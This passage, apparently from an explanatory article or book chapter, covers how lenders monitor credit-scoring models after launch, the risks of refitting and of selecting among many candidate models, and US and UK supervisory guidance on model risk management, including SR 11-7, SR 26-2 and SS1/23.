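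After launch, the lender has to monitor the model's results, and some failures show up much sooner than others. In the bank-balance example, the default rate was 8% instead of the predicted 6%. The lender would need about 1,200 completed loans for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A drop in AUC from 0.76 to 0.74 is far harder to detect. Even if the lender knew the original AUC exactly, it would need about 1,600 defaulters, or 32,000 loans at a default rate of 5%. The lender can therefore get a warning years earlier by comparing predicted and actual defaults than by tracking AUC.

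Refitting on newer loans helps when the population has changed and then remains stable for a while. For the subprime loans made in 2006, it removed only about two-fifths of the error. Refitting can also make the model learn a misleading pattern, as with the lender that forgot why it had turned down drivers of white cars. Each refit is also another round of selection. A lender that builds a new model every quarter, and adopts it whenever it beats the old one on much the same validation loans, risks gradually selecting models that fit those loans by chance.

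### What bank supervisors ask for

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), American supervisors called on banks to review every model at least once a year and to compare its forecasts with outcomes from a period the developers had not used. Validation was generally to be done by people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is looser in several ways. A bank now decides how often to validate a model based on the model's purpose and the bank's own circumstances. The quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. SR 26-2 mentions out-of-sample and out-of-time tests as examples of what testing may include. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion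 in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. In its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use them. In November, according to Newsroom America, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence" without creating new expectations for the banks.

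The British approach is more specific. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These firms should set clear criteria for choosing between candidate models, test performance under a range of economic conditions, and compare the chosen model with alternatives where practicable. Validators should be independent of developers and have separate reporting lines. Once a model is in use, the firm should monitor it against thresholds based on its development tests, and consider restricting its use after a significant breach. The regulator made a small change in April 2026. According to its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), meeting these expectations is not a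 condition for getting an internal model approved.

The 2011 letter and SR 26-2 don't call for banks to report how many models they tried, and neither do the sections of SS1/23 on testing, selecting and documenting models. SS1/23 comes closest, because validators must examine the evidence from a model's development, including the choice of variables, and could reasonably ask for a log of every candidate. But the documentation only has to let an outside expert understand the model and replicate its results. An expert could reproduce the winning AUC of 0.769 exactly without learning about the 99 other candidates.
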